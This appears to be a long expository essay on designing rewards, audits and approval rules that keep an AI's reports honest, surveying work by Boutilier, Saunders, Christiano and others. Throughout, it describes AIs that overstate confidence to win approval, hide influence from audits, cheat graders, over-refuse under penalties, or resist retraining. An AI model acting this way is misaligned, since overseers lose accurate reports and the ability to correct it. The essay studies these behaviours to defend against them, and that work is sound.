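Now suppose the plant's overseer adds a Brier score and inspects the pipes every evening. After an alarm, when the chance of a leak is 50%, the AI's best lie is the smallest one that keeps the plant running, a report of just under 10%. The AI still lies, because this lowers its expected accuracy score by about 0.4² = 0.16 and raises expected output by half a unit.

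If the overseer multiplied the score by four, this lie would lower the AI's expected score by 0.64. But an AI that believed the chance of a leak was 11% could still lower its report by just over one percentage point. This would lower its expected score by about 0.0004 and raise the expected output by 0.89 units. An AI whose belief is close enough to the overseer's threshold gains by reporting a number on the other side, whatever the multiplier.

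A model from 2012 deals with this directly. Boutilier, in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, adds together the expert's payment and whatever the overseer's decision is worth to the expert. He proves that the expert has no reason to misreport if and only if the payment has the form

payment = a proper score for the report − the value of the decision to the expert.

If the score is strictly proper, an honest report is strictly best for the AI. At the plant, the overseer would reward the AI with its Brier score and deduct one unit for each day the plant runs normally. The deduction cancels what the AI gains from output, leaving only the score, so lying after an alarm leaves the AI 0.16 worse off.

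If the overseer also gives the reward for output, withholding that reward has the same effect as the deduction, but then the AI has no incentive to produce anything. The deduction is more useful when the stake comes from a source other than the overseer. Boutilier's example is a division head who forecasts demand for a new product and will gain influence in the company if the product is developed.

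The overseer could also compensate the AI for decisions it dislikes, for example by giving it one unit of reward for every day the plant was idle and the inspectors found no leak. The AI would then receive the same reward whatever it reported. This would remove its reason to lie without giving it a reason to be honest, so the overseer would have to add a score for accuracy.

An expert who is free to stay silent may prefer to say nothing and hope for its favourite decision. To make sure the expert reports whatever it believes will happen, the overseer has to guarantee it at least as much as that decision is worth to it, which takes a large reward when their interests conflict directly. Boutilier notes that an overseer who can compel a forecast does not need to offer this guarantee. A developer can probably compel forecasts from an AI it trains by treating silence as another kind of report.

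The deduction requires the overseer to know how much the AI values each decision under each outcome. Boutilier also analyzes the case where the overseer knows these values only roughly. If it can place each value within a range of width δ and always uses the midpoint, the AI can gain at most δ by misreporting. Under the Brier score, a misstatement of size d lowers the AI's expected score by d², so the AI will misstate by at most √δ. If δ is 0.01 units, the AI may misstate by up to 10 percentage points. Reducing this to one point requires a δ of 0.0001 units.

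The AI needs less information, because the overseer can keep its decision rule secret and promise to deduct the value of whatever decision the overseer takes, as long as the AI can verify that decision afterwards. Boutilier also notes that misreports harm the overseer only if they change the decision, so he suggests scores that penalise misreports most heavily near the thresholds where that can happen, such as 10% at the plant.

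### Raising the bar for approval

Some overseers can't make deductions, for example because someone else has already trained the AI. In *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, Lovén and Tarkoma (2026) ask what such an overseer can achieve with its decision rule alone.

In their model, an AI wants to carry out an action without human review, such as releasing a software update. It knows the chance p that the action will succeed and reports a chance r. The overseer has announced in advance that it will approve with probability q(r). Approval is worth γ to the AI, and accuracy has a weight of β. With the Brier score, the AI chooses r to maximise

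γ q(r) − β (r − p)².

The rest of the Brier loss, p(1 − p), is the same for every report, so we can ignore it. The AI's choice depends only on γ/β, the ratio of its stake to the weight on accuracy.

Suppose a successful update is worth 1 unit to the overseer, a failed one −4 and a refusal 0. If the update succeeds with probability p, approving it is worth p − 4(1 − p) = 5p − 4 on average, so the overseer breaks even at p = 0.8. Suppose also that the AI's stake-to-accuracy ratio is 0.01. Overstating p by 0.1 lowers the AI's expected accuracy score by 0.1² = 0.01, so the AI is willing to overstate by up to 10 percentage points to win approval.

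An overseer that trusts the reports will approve everything at or above 80%. This lets in AIs whose real chance of success is as low as 70%. With the bar at 90%, the AIs that get approval are exactly those with a real chance of 80% or more:

| Real chance of success | Report and decision, bar at 80% | Report and decision, bar at 90% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 65% | 65%, refusal | 65%, refusal |
| 75% | 80%, approval | 75%, refusal |
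| 85% | 85%, approval | 90%, approval |
| 95% | 95%, approval | 95%, approval |

The higher bar produces the right decision every time, although AIs with a real chance between 80% and 90% now overstate it. If the real chances are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, the overseer earns an average of 0.1 units per request with the bar at 90% and 0.075 with the bar at 80%.

Lovén and Tarkoma call this higher bar the reserve report. It is the report at which an AI exactly at the break-even point would lose as much from inaccuracy as it would gain from approval. With the Brier score, the reserve is the break-even probability plus √(γ/β). They prove that a bar at the reserve sorts the AIs perfectly under any strictly proper score, provided the stake isn't too large. The overseer needs to know which score the AI faces, but not how common each level of confidence is. With the logarithmic score and the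 same ratio of 0.01, the bar should be at about 85.2%.

The overseer also has to keep to the bar it announced. An AI that reported 85% might well deserve approval, but if the overseer made exceptions for such reports, it would in effect lower the bar to 85% and start approving AIs with a real chance of 75%.

### Why the best rule produces overstatement

A gentler approval rule wouldn't make all the AIs honest if approval still depended on their reports. If raising a report by d increased the chance of approval by more than d²/0.01, some AI would gain by doing it. Under a rule that keeps every AI honest, a rise of one percentage point in the report can therefore add at most one percentage point to the chance of approval. A rise of a tenth of a point can add at most a hundredth of a point, so a thousand such steps, from a report of 0 to one of 100%, can add at most 10 points. With smaller steps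 this limit shrinks towards zero, so the rule must approve every report with the same probability.

Earlier work, including Boutilier's, had shown that a proper score can fail to produce honest reports when the report affects a decision. Lovén and Tarkoma add that the overseer causes this failure by using the decision rule that serves it best. As long as the stake is small enough for perfect sorting, that rule always makes some AIs overstate. An honesty reward can therefore lead to perfect decisions even though some of the reports are overstated.

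With the bar at 90%, the overseer also can't recover the honest numbers afterwards, because AIs with real chances of success anywhere between 80% and 90% all send the same report. It could recover them if it instead approved each request with a probability equal to the report. Nearly every AI would then overstate by the same half a percentage point, which the overseer could subtract. But an AI with a 70% chance of success would win approval about 70% of the time.

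If the overseer needs the report only to approve or refuse, the misreporting does no harm. It matters when someone else relies on the number. Lovén and Tarkoma mention a clinician who reads a triage score, an average of many forecasts that all err in the same direction, and an insurance premium based on a reported risk. In such cases the overseer has to restore honesty with Boutilier's deduction, which takes exactly γ from the AI's reward for each approval. The overseer can then lower the bar back to 80%. The decisions are no better than with the bar at 90%, but the reports are honest.

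### How large a stake the bar can handle

The overseer can raise the bar only to 100%, the highest possible report. An AI at the break-even point of 80% therefore loses at most 0.2² = 0.04 by overstating. If the stake-to-accuracy ratio is above 0.04, even a bar at 100% lets in some AIs below 80%.

In general, the largest ratio the overseer can handle with the Brier score is (1 − break-even)², which shrinks quickly as failures become worse. An overseer with the plant's payoffs needs a 90% chance of avoiding a leak, so the limit is 0.01. For an action that needs a 99% chance of success, the limit is 0.0001, so accuracy must be weighted at least 10,000 times as heavily as approval. The method is therefore hardest to use for the most dangerous decisions. The logarithmic score has no such limit, because an AI that claims certainty and is wrong receives an infinite loss. Capping that loss would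 bring a limit back.

Above the limit, the overseer can still reduce the stake by approving only some of the time. Suppose the ratio is 0.09 and the break-even point is again 80%. The overseer can reject every report below 100% and approve 0.04/0.09, or about 44%, of the rest at random. The chance of approval is then worth 0.04 to the AI, so only AIs with a real chance of 80% or more report 100%. The overseer gets about 44% of what it would earn from perfect sorting. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that no rule that rejects nearly every AI below the break-even point does better. They leave open whether a rule that approves some of those AIs could earn more overall.

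### How sudden the bar has to be

With a bar at 90%, the overseer rejects a request reported at 89.9% but approves one reported at 90%, and a real approval process may have to be more gradual. For example, the overseer might send a smaller share of requests to human reviewers as the reported confidence rises. Lovén and Tarkoma show that the rule can be gradual, as long as it is allowed to become steep enough. With the Brier score, the required steepness is 2/(reserve − break-even). In the example, this is 2/0.1 = 20, or 20 percentage points of approval probability for each percentage point of the report. The overseer could start approving requests at 85% and raise the approval probability linearly to 100% at 90%.

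This is because an AI with a real chance just above 80% must be willing to overstate it all the way to 90%. As its report approaches 90%, each extra point makes it lose about 0.002 in accuracy. An extra 20 points of approval adds 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.002, just enough to offset this loss.

Under a flatter rule, the AI stops inflating its report sooner, before approval is certain. Suppose the probability of approval rises in a straight line from zero at a report of 80% to one at a report of 90%, which is half as steep. AIs near the break-even point then overstate by five points. An AI with an 82% chance of success reports 87% and wins approval 70% of the time. One with a 78% chance reports 83% and wins approval 30% of the time, even though the overseer would want to refuse it. For small shortfalls in steepness, the best available rule loses an amount roughly proportional to the cube of the shortfall,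 so the overseer loses very little. A perfectly smooth rule can get arbitrarily close to perfect sorting but never achieve it.

### Knowing the stake

All of this depends on the overseer's estimate of the stake-to-accuracy ratio. If the real ratio is 0.04 rather than 0.01, AIs will overstate their chances by up to 20 points, so a bar at 90% lets in AIs whose real chance is as low as 70%. With evenly spread chances, the overseer then earns 0.075 units per request, compared with 0.1 from perfect sorting and zero with the bar at 80%. If the AI has no stake at all, the bar at 90% refuses honest AIs whose chances are between 80% and 90%. The overseer again earns 0.075 units per request, but would have earned the full 0.1 with the bar at 80%.

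A developer knows the weights in its own reward function and can lower the ratio by giving accuracy more weight. The overstatement then shrinks and the right bar moves down towards 80%. But the weights are only a rough guide to a trained system's stake, because the system may not aim at what training rewarded and may have a stake outside the reward function, such as avoiding retraining.

Checking the reports against outcomes can improve the estimate, but slowly. Lovén and Tarkoma calculate that the number of outcomes needed to detect an overstatement of size Δ grows in proportion to 1/Δ², so detecting an overstatement half as large takes four times as many outcomes. Their model covers only a single report. An overseer who could later withdraw an AI's freedom to act might deter some overstatement, but Lovén and Tarkoma leave this case open.

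### When nobody sees what a refused action would have done

Lovén and Tarkoma's model scores every report against the outcome, even when the overseer refuses the request. This is a strong assumption when the AI is asking to act. If the overseer refuses a software update, it won't learn whether the update would have worked unless a person releases the update anyway or a test settles the question. Boutilier's model makes a similar assumption, since the expert forecasts something the overseer will see whatever it decides.

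Suppose that the overseer can score only the requests it approves. The AI then chooses between being approved and scored, or being refused and not scored, so the p(1 − p) part of the Brier loss matters again. Suppose also that approval is worth 0.01 to the AI. With a 95% chance of success, it expects a loss of 0.0475 if it reports honestly and wins approval, so it does better to report a low chance and be refused. Only AIs with a chance of success of about 99% or more still seek approval.

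The opposite happens if the developer sets the reward to 1 minus the Brier loss. Every AI then wants approval, and even one certain to fail gains by reporting 90%. Adding 1 to the score changes which AIs ask for approval here, although it would make no difference if the overseer scored every report.

The overseer can solve this by choosing the right constant. In the software example, it can move the bar back to 80%, pay 0.15 minus the Brier loss after an approval, and pay nothing after a refusal. An AI with exactly an 80% chance then expects 0.15 − 0.16 + 0.01 = 0 from an honest report, including the value of approval, so it is indifferent. AIs with a higher chance gain by seeking approval and do best by reporting honestly. AIs with a lower chance would lose by seeking it, but they have no strict incentive to report their exact probability. This payment is one case of the general formula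 Lovén and Tarkoma derive for all payments that keep an AI honest.

The overseer still needs to know the AI's stake to set the constant, which is 0.16 minus the 0.01 the AI gains from approval. The payment also depends on how well the task went. Including the value of approval, an AI that reports 80% gains 0.12 if the update succeeds and loses 0.48 if it fails, which is 12% of the overseer's gain or loss. The AI therefore receives a share in the result, the kind of payment that Oesterheld and Conitzer's theorem requires when the overseer sees only the outcome of the action it chose.

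An overseer who wants to keep the honesty reward separate can instead approve some low reports at random. If the overseer approves 5% of the requests below the bar and divides their accuracy loss by 0.05, the AI's expected loss is the same as if the overseer saw every outcome. Low reports now have some chance of approval, so the AI gains slightly less by overstating, and the bar moves to about 89.7%. Randomising also leads to some bad approvals and makes the scores much noisier.

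### When the AI may be hostile

An overseer may know too little about the AI's stake to set a payment or a bar. In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2025) analyse an extreme case in which the AI either shares the overseer's aims or wants the exact opposite, and the overseer doesn't know which. The overseer protects itself by controlling what the AI can distinguish, without using payments.

In one example, an overseer decides which patients should get a risky treatment. Treating a patient who needs it is worth 1, treating one who doesn't is worth −1, and leaving a patient untreated is worth 0. Past data show that 40% of patients need the treatment. The overseer gives the AI one more attribute of each patient and asks how that attribute relates to need. The overseer then treats every group in which, according to the AI, at least half the patients need treatment. A hostile AI can lie, but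 the overseer would detect the lie if the answer didn't match the known 40%.

Suppose the attribute divides the patients into groups of 40% and 60%, and the smaller group contains exactly those who need treatment. A friendly AI reveals this, and the overseer earns 0.4 per patient. A hostile AI reports that nobody in the smaller group needs treatment and that two thirds of the larger group do. Two thirds of 60% is 40%, so the claim fits the data. The overseer treats the whole larger group, none of whom need it, and loses 0.6 per patient.

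The overseer can limit the damage with an attribute that singles out only a small group. If the group is 1% of patients, the AI can affect the treatment of only that 1%. To get the other 99% treated, it would have to claim that at least half of them needed treatment, which would contradict the 40% total. This safeguard works for groups under 20% of patients. At 20% or more, the AI can choose which of the two groups the overseer treats.

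The overseer's best choice then depends on how likely the AI is to be hostile:

| Attribute given to the AI | Payoff if friendly | Payoff if hostile | Best when the chance of hostility is |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Singles out 40% of patients | 0.4 | −0.6 | below one third |
| Singles out just under 20% | 0.2 | −0.2 | between one third and one half |
| None | 0 | 0 | above one half |

If fewer than a third or more than two thirds of patients need treatment, the intermediate option is never strictly best. In that case, the overseer should give the AI the fully useful attribute when hostility is less likely than not, and no attribute when it is more likely than not. With several groups of patients, the overseer can choose separately for each. As the overseer grows more suspicious, it first restricts the AI in some of the groups where between one third and two thirds of patients need treatment,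 starting with those where that share is furthest from half.

This remedy requires the overseer to estimate how likely the AI is to be hostile, but not how much the AI would gain from any decision. The overseer also needs reliable data on how many patients need treatment and how common each attribute is, because those facts limit the lies the AI can tell. The payoffs in the table are extremes because they assume an AI that knows everything and an attribute that could separate the patients perfectly. A real hostile AI might do less harm, and a real friendly one might do less good.

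In an extension, Fudenberg and Liang let the overseer limit how informative the attributes can be. When at most a third of patients need treatment and the overseer is moderately suspicious, it should choose attributes that could identify patients who certainly need treatment, and group all the others together. The AI can then provide decisive evidence for treating someone but not against it. A hostile AI still lies, but its lies affect fewer patients. However, the overseer also learns less from a friendly AI.

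## Theory: spot checks, penalties and payment for admissions

Sometimes the overseer can check a report later by reading a log, rerunning a test or opening a pipe. Checking every report usually takes too long, so the overseer checks some and penalises the lies it finds. An AI that expects this may stop lying, but it may also stop making claims the overseer could check.

### Scaling the penalty to the chance of detection

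Suppose a lie gains the AI an amount G and the overseer detects it with probability q. If the AI keeps the gain either way, a penalty F makes the lie unprofitable on average when

qF > G, or F > G/q.

To deter a lie worth 1 unit, the penalty must be above 2 if the overseer catches half of such lies, and above 100 if it catches one in a hundred. In *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, Saunders proposes this rule for training AI systems and traces it to Jeremy Bentham's *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789). Bentham wrote that punishment must grow "in proportion as it falls short in point of certainty".

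One of Saunders's examples is an AI that writes essays using a library and might plagiarise one of the books. The overseer has time to compare each essay with only a few books. If it picks ten at random out of 10,000, it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the copied one, so the penalty has to exceed 1,000 times the gain to deter copying. The overseer doesn't need to know which essays look suspicious, as long as every copied essay has some chance of detection and the AI knows it.

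If the overseer also takes back the gain, the condition becomes q(G + F) > G, and a somewhat smaller penalty is enough. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) uses this condition and adds the effort of writing each report. Under the paper's payoffs, a lie that takes more effort than an honest report can be deterred with a smaller penalty, but the printed inequality reverses the sign of the effort term.

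### Audits on top of a score

Audits might also help with forecasts that change what they predict, where proper scoring rules fail. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, gives the forecaster a score for accuracy and subtracts an expected audit cost that grows with the misstatement. Take the bank whose chance of a run is 30% plus half of whatever probability the AI announces. The honest forecast is 60%, but under the Brier score alone the AI does best to announce that a run is certain. Suppose an audit now exposes a misstatement of size d with probability d² and carries a penalty of c. If the AI announces r, its expected loss is

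0.3 − 0.1r + c(r − 0.6)².

For any c above 0.125, this is lowest at r = 0.6 + 0.05/c. A penalty of 0.5 brings the forecast down to 70%, a penalty of 5 to 61%, and a penalty of 50 to 60.1%. No finite penalty brings it to 60%, because a very small exaggeration adds almost nothing to the audit penalty and still improves the score. Chan proves that every strictly proper score has this problem, both when forecasts move the outcome's probability towards the forecast value, as at the bank, and when extreme forecasts move it back towards 50%. The exceptions are events whose real chance is 0, 50% or 100%.

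Chan's remedy is to replace the score with a fixed reward, regardless of the forecast or the outcome. Only the audit penalty then depends on the forecast, so the AI announces 60%. This keeps the reward for honesty separate from results, but it works only if the chance of failing the audit is lowest at the honest forecast. Chan concedes that an inaccurate forecast may look just as plausible as the true one, and also says it is unclear how to impose an audit penalty on an algorithm. In reinforcement learning, a negative reward is the obvious way to do that, so finding a good enough audit is probably harder.

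### Honest mistakes and silence

Bentham also held that punishment should never exceed what his rules require. An overseer with perfect audits can ignore that advice. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) studies cases such as benefit applicants who may understate their savings, and proves that raising the penalty can only help the auditor. But in its model the applicants know their own savings, and an honest report never draws a penalty. An AI with a faulty sensor could be penalized for an honest report that turns out to be wrong.

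Suppose the plant's AI can state "leak" or "no leak", or say nothing. It earns 1 for a true statement, loses λ for a false one and gets 0 for saying nothing. If its confidence is p, its expected reward for speaking is p − λ(1 − p), so it speaks only when p is above λ/(1 + λ). That threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1, about 91% for 10 and about 95% for 20.

After an alarm, the AI is only 50% sure either way, so with any penalty above 1 it says nothing on all 180 alarm days. When there is no alarm, it is 98.8% sure there is no leak, and it keeps reporting "no leak" until the penalty reaches 81. With a penalty between 1 and 81, the AI therefore reports only on the days without an alarm and says nothing when the overseer most needs a warning. An overseer who understood this could treat the AI's silence as an alarm, but couldn't tell how serious it was.

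If an overseer checks one statement in ten instead of all of them, it can multiply the penalty by ten without changing the expected penalty for an honest mistake. But that expected penalty does rise if the overseer scales up the penalty because deliberate lies are hard to spot. Suppose a check exposes every honest mistake but only one in ten deliberate lies, because the AI disguises them. Deterring a lie worth 1 unit then takes a penalty above 10, and every honest mistake the overseer checks receives that full penalty.

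Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, trained small language models with this payment. On logic puzzles, penalties of 1 to 5 cut wrong answers from about 15% to under 2%, and most of the puzzles the models declined were hard ones. With a penalty of 20, the model declined every puzzle. On difficult mathematics problems, a penalty of 10 cut wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75%, but the model declined 34% of the problems and its correct answers fell from about 89% to about 63%. It lost roughly three correct answers for each error it avoided, which is worthwhile only if avoiding one error matters more than losing three correct answers.

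Training can also make a model refuse more often than the penalty justifies. With a penalty of 1, a model should answer whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, report one model that answered 23.0% of a set of factual questions correctly before any training and 11.9% after training with this penalty, when it refused to answer 83.0% of them. They attribute the drop to the training method, which samples several answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Early on, many groups contain only wrong answers and refusals, so the refusals are reinforced. Once the model refuses everything, all the scores are equal and it stops learning. Gao and colleagues instead reward a refusal only when none of the sampled answers is right. For another model, this raised correct answers from 34.9% to 42.7%, but wrong answers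 also rose, from 11.5% to 16.7%.

An AI that is unsure whether it is breaking a rule may also change its actions as well as its reports. Saunders imagines the essay-writing AI choosing between Shakespeare and an obscure blog post. It picks the blog post, even if an essay on Shakespeare would be more valuable, because so many people have written about Shakespeare that it might repeat one of them by accident. The AI also comes to prefer actions that would be hard to detect if they turned out to break the rules. Saunders would rather make the penalty depend on how likely the AI thinks it is to be breaking a rule, but that requires the overseer to know the chance of detection. A cautious estimate of that chance removes only part of the problem.

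### When the report decides what gets checked

An AI system gains even more by staying silent if its silence also prevents an audit. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, ask a language model how much each part of its input influenced its answer. The overseer checks a part by replacing it three times and counting how often the answer changes. With only three trials, the count is noisy, so even an honest report loses points. If a part really changes the answer half the time, reporting 50% loses 0.25/3 ≈ 0.083 on average under a Brier-type score each time the overseer checks it.

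If the overseer spends most of its checks on the parts that the model calls important, a part reported as having no influence goes unchecked and incurs no penalty. In simulations, an agent that maximised its score under this rule reported zero influence for 36.9% of the parts. With a bonus for each reported part that the overseer checked, the agent instead claimed an influence of about 0.39 for parts that had none. Reserving 10% of the checks and spreading them evenly, whatever the model reported, brought truthful reports to about 98% without changing the total number of checks.

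Zhang and colleagues also offered five commercial language models a menu of possible reports. When the menu listed each report's expected payoff, the models overwhelmingly hid influence under the report-driven rule and reported honestly under a fixed one. They adapted much less when they saw only a description of the rule. Current models may not work out such incentives for themselves, but reinforcement learning could still find them by trial and error.

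### A reduced charge for admissions

An overseer can also invite the AI to report its own misconduct. Kaplow and Shavell's *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994) analyses self-reporting in law enforcement, where companies sometimes report their own breaches of environmental or safety rules.

Suppose a violation gains the offender 10, the authority detects 20% of violations and the fine is 60. The expected fine is 0.2 × 60 = 12, so a hidden violation is worth −2 on average and the fine deters it. If offenders who come forward pay 11.9 instead, a violation followed by an admission is worth −1.9. Obeying the rule is still best, but anyone who has already broken it does better to admit it. Someone who would gain 15 commits the violation under either scheme, but reports it only under the second. Kaplow and Shavell identify two benefits of the second scheme. The authority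 saves the effort of detecting those who come forward, and offenders make a certain payment instead of risking a larger fine.

The scheme is somewhat difficult to apply to AI training. The overseer has to know the detection rate. If the overseer actually catches only 15% of violations, the expected fine is 9, and the AI gains by cheating and hiding it. The average difference between hiding and admitting is also only 0.1, which is tiny compared with the noise. A hidden violation earns 10 four times out of five and −50 otherwise, a standard deviation of 24, so a learner would need tens of thousands of examples to notice the difference. Charging 10.5 for an admission would widen the difference to 1.5, but would no longer deter violations that gain between 10.5 and 12.

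Doubt is also a problem here, because an AI that thinks there is an even chance it broke a rule expects to lose 6 by staying silent and 11.9 by admitting a violation. It admits one only when it is more than 99% sure it broke the rule, so the overseer doesn't learn about the unclear cases.

### Free admission

The alternative is not to penalize the model for what it admits. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) describes training in which the model answers and then writes a separate confession, which is rewarded only for honesty. The paper compares this to an anonymous tip line where the model can turn itself in, collect a reward and still keep whatever it earned by cheating.

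An honest confession can earn more than a false one even if the judge of the confessions is often fooled. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50% chance of tricking the grader. Cheating then earns more on the task. A false confession might also trick its judge half the time. But a model that cheated can usually show exactly how it did so, and if the judge accepts an honest confession more than half the time, confessing honestly earns more. This works best for deliberate cheating. In OpenAI's experiments, models were more likely not to confess when they had broken an instruction because they were confused.

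Letting an AI admit cheating without penalty doesn't deter cheating, because training still rewards the cheating. Penalizing admitted cheating is therefore better when the aim is to reduce cheating, the overseer already catches a known share of it, and the AI can tell when it has broken a rule. Admission without penalty suits the more common situation in training, where the overseer misses most of the cheating and mainly needs to find out about it. The developer can then fix the task, which stops the cheating in a way that penalizing one model would not.

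A reader commenting on the online post *rlvr that rewards red teaming the training environment* (August 2026) suggests a compromise on the task reward, in which training would reinforce the admission on its own and the developer could discard the run in which the model cheated. The reader advises against penalising that run, since this might teach the model to cheat in ways that it wouldn't report. Discarding the run seems to carry a milder form of this risk, because training would still reinforce cheating that the model didn't admit.

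### Paying more for a reported flaw than for a pass

Roger Dearnaley's *Reporting Tasks as Reward-Hackable* (2026) proposes rewarding models for reporting flawed tasks, rather than merely forgiving them for cheating. During training, a model could report that a task is open to reward hacking, meaning that a flaw in the scoring allows a high score without doing the work. If judges accepted the report, the model would score higher than if it had passed the task, perhaps 110% of the normal score. Dearnaley had not tested the idea.

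Suppose a model earns a reward of 1 for a pass and 1.1 for an accepted report. If using the flaw lets the model pass every time, reporting it instead earns more on average only if the judges accept more than 1/1.1, or about 91%, of true reports. Dearnaley expects true reports to be easy to verify, because a model that has found a flaw can submit two nearly identical bad answers, one that uses the flaw and passes, and one that doesn't use it and fails.

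The bonus also creates a reason to report flaws that don't exist. Take a sound but hard task that the model solves 2% of the time, and judges who wrongly accept 5% of false reports. An honest attempt earns 0.02 on average, and a false report earns 0.05 × 1.1 = 0.055. To remove the advantage, the overseer needs a penalty F for rejected reports such that

0.055 − 0.95F < 0.02,

which means an F of about 0.04. That is small enough to do little harm to honest reporters, but it depends heavily on the judges:

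| False reports the judges accept | Average reward without a penalty | Penalty needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 0.055 | 0.04 |
| 20% | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| 50% | 0.55 | 1.06 |

Training is likely to raise the acceptance rate, since it reinforces whatever persuades the judges. Another comment on the August post raises this objection. The comment that suggested discarding the run also proposes giving the reported instructions to a weaker model and seeing whether its score rises sharply, a check that is harder to pass by persuasion.

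A penalty of 0.04 deters knowingly false reports, but not guesses. If the judges accept 90% of true reports and 5% of false ones, a model that estimates a 1% chance of a flaw still gains by reporting it instead of making an honest attempt. To stop the model from reporting flaws that it thinks are probably not there, the penalty would have to be about 0.96, nearly the value of a pass, and it would also punish honest mistakes.

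Dearnaley wants to treat occasional mistakes gently. After a rejected report, the model would normally get no reward or penalty and would face the same task again without the option to report. On its own, this rule would let a model get an extra chance at reward by making a false report, which would be worth 0.055 + 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.074 on the hard task. Dearnaley therefore also proposes penalties for models that report too often, and includes some tasks that the developer is confident are secure, where any report of a flaw would be suspicious. Other tasks would contain a known flaw, and a model that exploited it without reporting it would get a severe penalty.

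These rewards have no effect until the model makes some reports for training to reinforce, so the developer would probably have to prompt for reports at first. Such prompts would also train the model to look for ways to cheat, and Dearnaley acknowledges that this could make it better at cheating.

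## Theory: questions whose answers the overseer cannot check

Spot checks deter lies only if a check can show whether the report was honest. Opening a pipe shows whether it leaks, but for many questions the overseer has no such test, or would misread the result. In those cases, the overseer can reward an answer only for seeming right. Rewarding honesty separately doesn't solve this problem, because somebody still has to decide which reports to reward.

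### What the overseer has to know

Paul Christiano, who helped develop methods for training AI systems from human feedback, called this the informed oversight problem in 2016. An overseer who rewards an AI for good actions needs to know what the AI knows about those actions. Otherwise, the AI can earn a high rating for an action it has good reason to think is bad.

The overseer may lack this knowledge even if it is more intelligent than the AI. Arbital's *Informed oversight*, an entry on a reference website about AI alignment, gives the example of a Sudoku with many solutions. The AI solves the puzzle and reports a few of the numbers. The overseer can solve the puzzle too, but its solution will probably be different, so it can't tell whether the AI's numbers belong to any solution. This case is easy to fix because an honest AI can show the rest of its solution, and the overseer can withhold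 the reward until it does.

The problem is harder if the overseer wants pictures of cats that contain no hidden messages. An AI that hid a message could prove it by revealing how to read the message, but an AI that hid nothing has no short proof of that. The overseer can't tell the two pictures apart, so it has to reward them equally. To detect a hidden message, it needs the AI to volunteer evidence against its own work. The overseer could also try to read the AI's reasoning, but it would have to understand how this particular AI thinks.

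### Why adding a reward for explanations fails

Christiano considered training the AI on a sum of two rewards, the overseer's rating of the action and a measure of how informative the AI's explanation is. Saunders points out in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations* that a good explanation sometimes lowers the rating of the action. The AI then gets the most total reward either by choosing an action that looks good and withholding the explanation, or by choosing an action because there is a lot to explain about it.

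Take the AI that writes essays and might copy from a library. Suppose the overseer rates an original essay at 5. It rates a copied one at 8 if it doesn't notice the copying and at 2 if it does. It also pays a bonus to an AI that explains what it copied:

| | Total with a bonus of 3 | Total with a bonus of 7 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original essay | 5 | 5 |
| Copied, no explanation | 8 | 8 |
| Copied and explained | 5 | 9 |

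Whatever the size of the bonus, the AI copies an essay rather than writing an original one, because a copy it doesn't admit to always earns 8. It admits to copying if the bonus is above 6 and keeps quiet if it is below 6. With the larger bonus, the overseer at least learns about the copying, but the AI is also rewarded for doing something it can then admit.

The sum fails because the task reward depends on what the report admits. Saunders proposes that the overseer rate the action before reading the explanation, then reward the explanation only for information the overseer didn't already have. If the bonus is 3, the first essay the AI copies and explains earns 8 + 3 = 11. The overseer remembers the trick, so the next copied essay earns 2 with no bonus, and the AI does better by writing an original essay, which earns 5.

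This works if the AI treats every essay as a separate episode, as Saunders assumes. An AI that cared about its total reward over three essays would get 11 + 5 + 5 = 21 by explaining the trick and 24 by keeping it secret. The explanation also has to help the overseer recognise similar tricks. Saunders adds that training may be slow, because each kind of explanation is rewarded only once, and that the AI may be able to use a trick well before it can explain it. Some tricks may have no explanation that generalises. The overseer also has to accept every kind of bad action at least once, which is tolerable for essays but not for leaks.

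Even then, the overseer can reward only the information it receives. It can't penalize an explanation for leaving out something the overseer never learns about.

### The diamond and the tampered camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, puts this omission at the centre of the problem. Its example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. One part of the AI, a predictor, takes recent camera footage and a proposed series of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge the predicted videos, and the AI carries out the actions whose predicted video looks good.

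Many of these action sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One might keep the diamond safe, while another might let a thief take it and leave a screen in front of the camera showing a picture of the diamond. Both produce the same video. But to predict that the camera will still show a diamond after the theft, the predictor must have represented the screen in some way, and the overseer would like to ask it about the screen.

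The overseer adds a reporter, a component that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions in ordinary language. The overseer trains it on cases where people are sure what happened, for example because a weaker AI was running the vault and tampered with the camera only in obvious ways. An honest reporter would find where the predictor represents the diamond and translate that into words. Another reporter could instead answer with what a person would conclude from the video. Christiano and colleagues call this a human simulator. The more general term is evaluation simulator, since the evaluator might be an AI.

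| What happens | What the video shows | Honest reporter: is the diamond there? | Evaluation simulator | Does training cover it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The diamond stays | Diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it openly | Empty pedestal | No | No | Yes |
| A thief takes it behind a perfect screen | Diamond | No | Yes | No |

The two reporters give the same answers throughout training, and so earn the same reward, unless people make mistakes in labeling. In that case the evaluation simulator does better. If people label 1,000 training examples and get ten wrong in a predictable way, the honest reporter agrees with 990 labels and the simulator agrees with all 1,000.

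Christiano and colleagues think that the honest reporter might well emerge from this training anyway, because the predictor has already inferred what is going on and translating its conclusions may be the most natural way to answer. But they wanted a method that would work however the predictor represents the world, so they tested proposals in a game between a "builder" and a "breaker". The builder proposes a training method, and the breaker wins by describing any possible case, however unlikely, in which the method would produce a dishonest reporter.

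### Better labels

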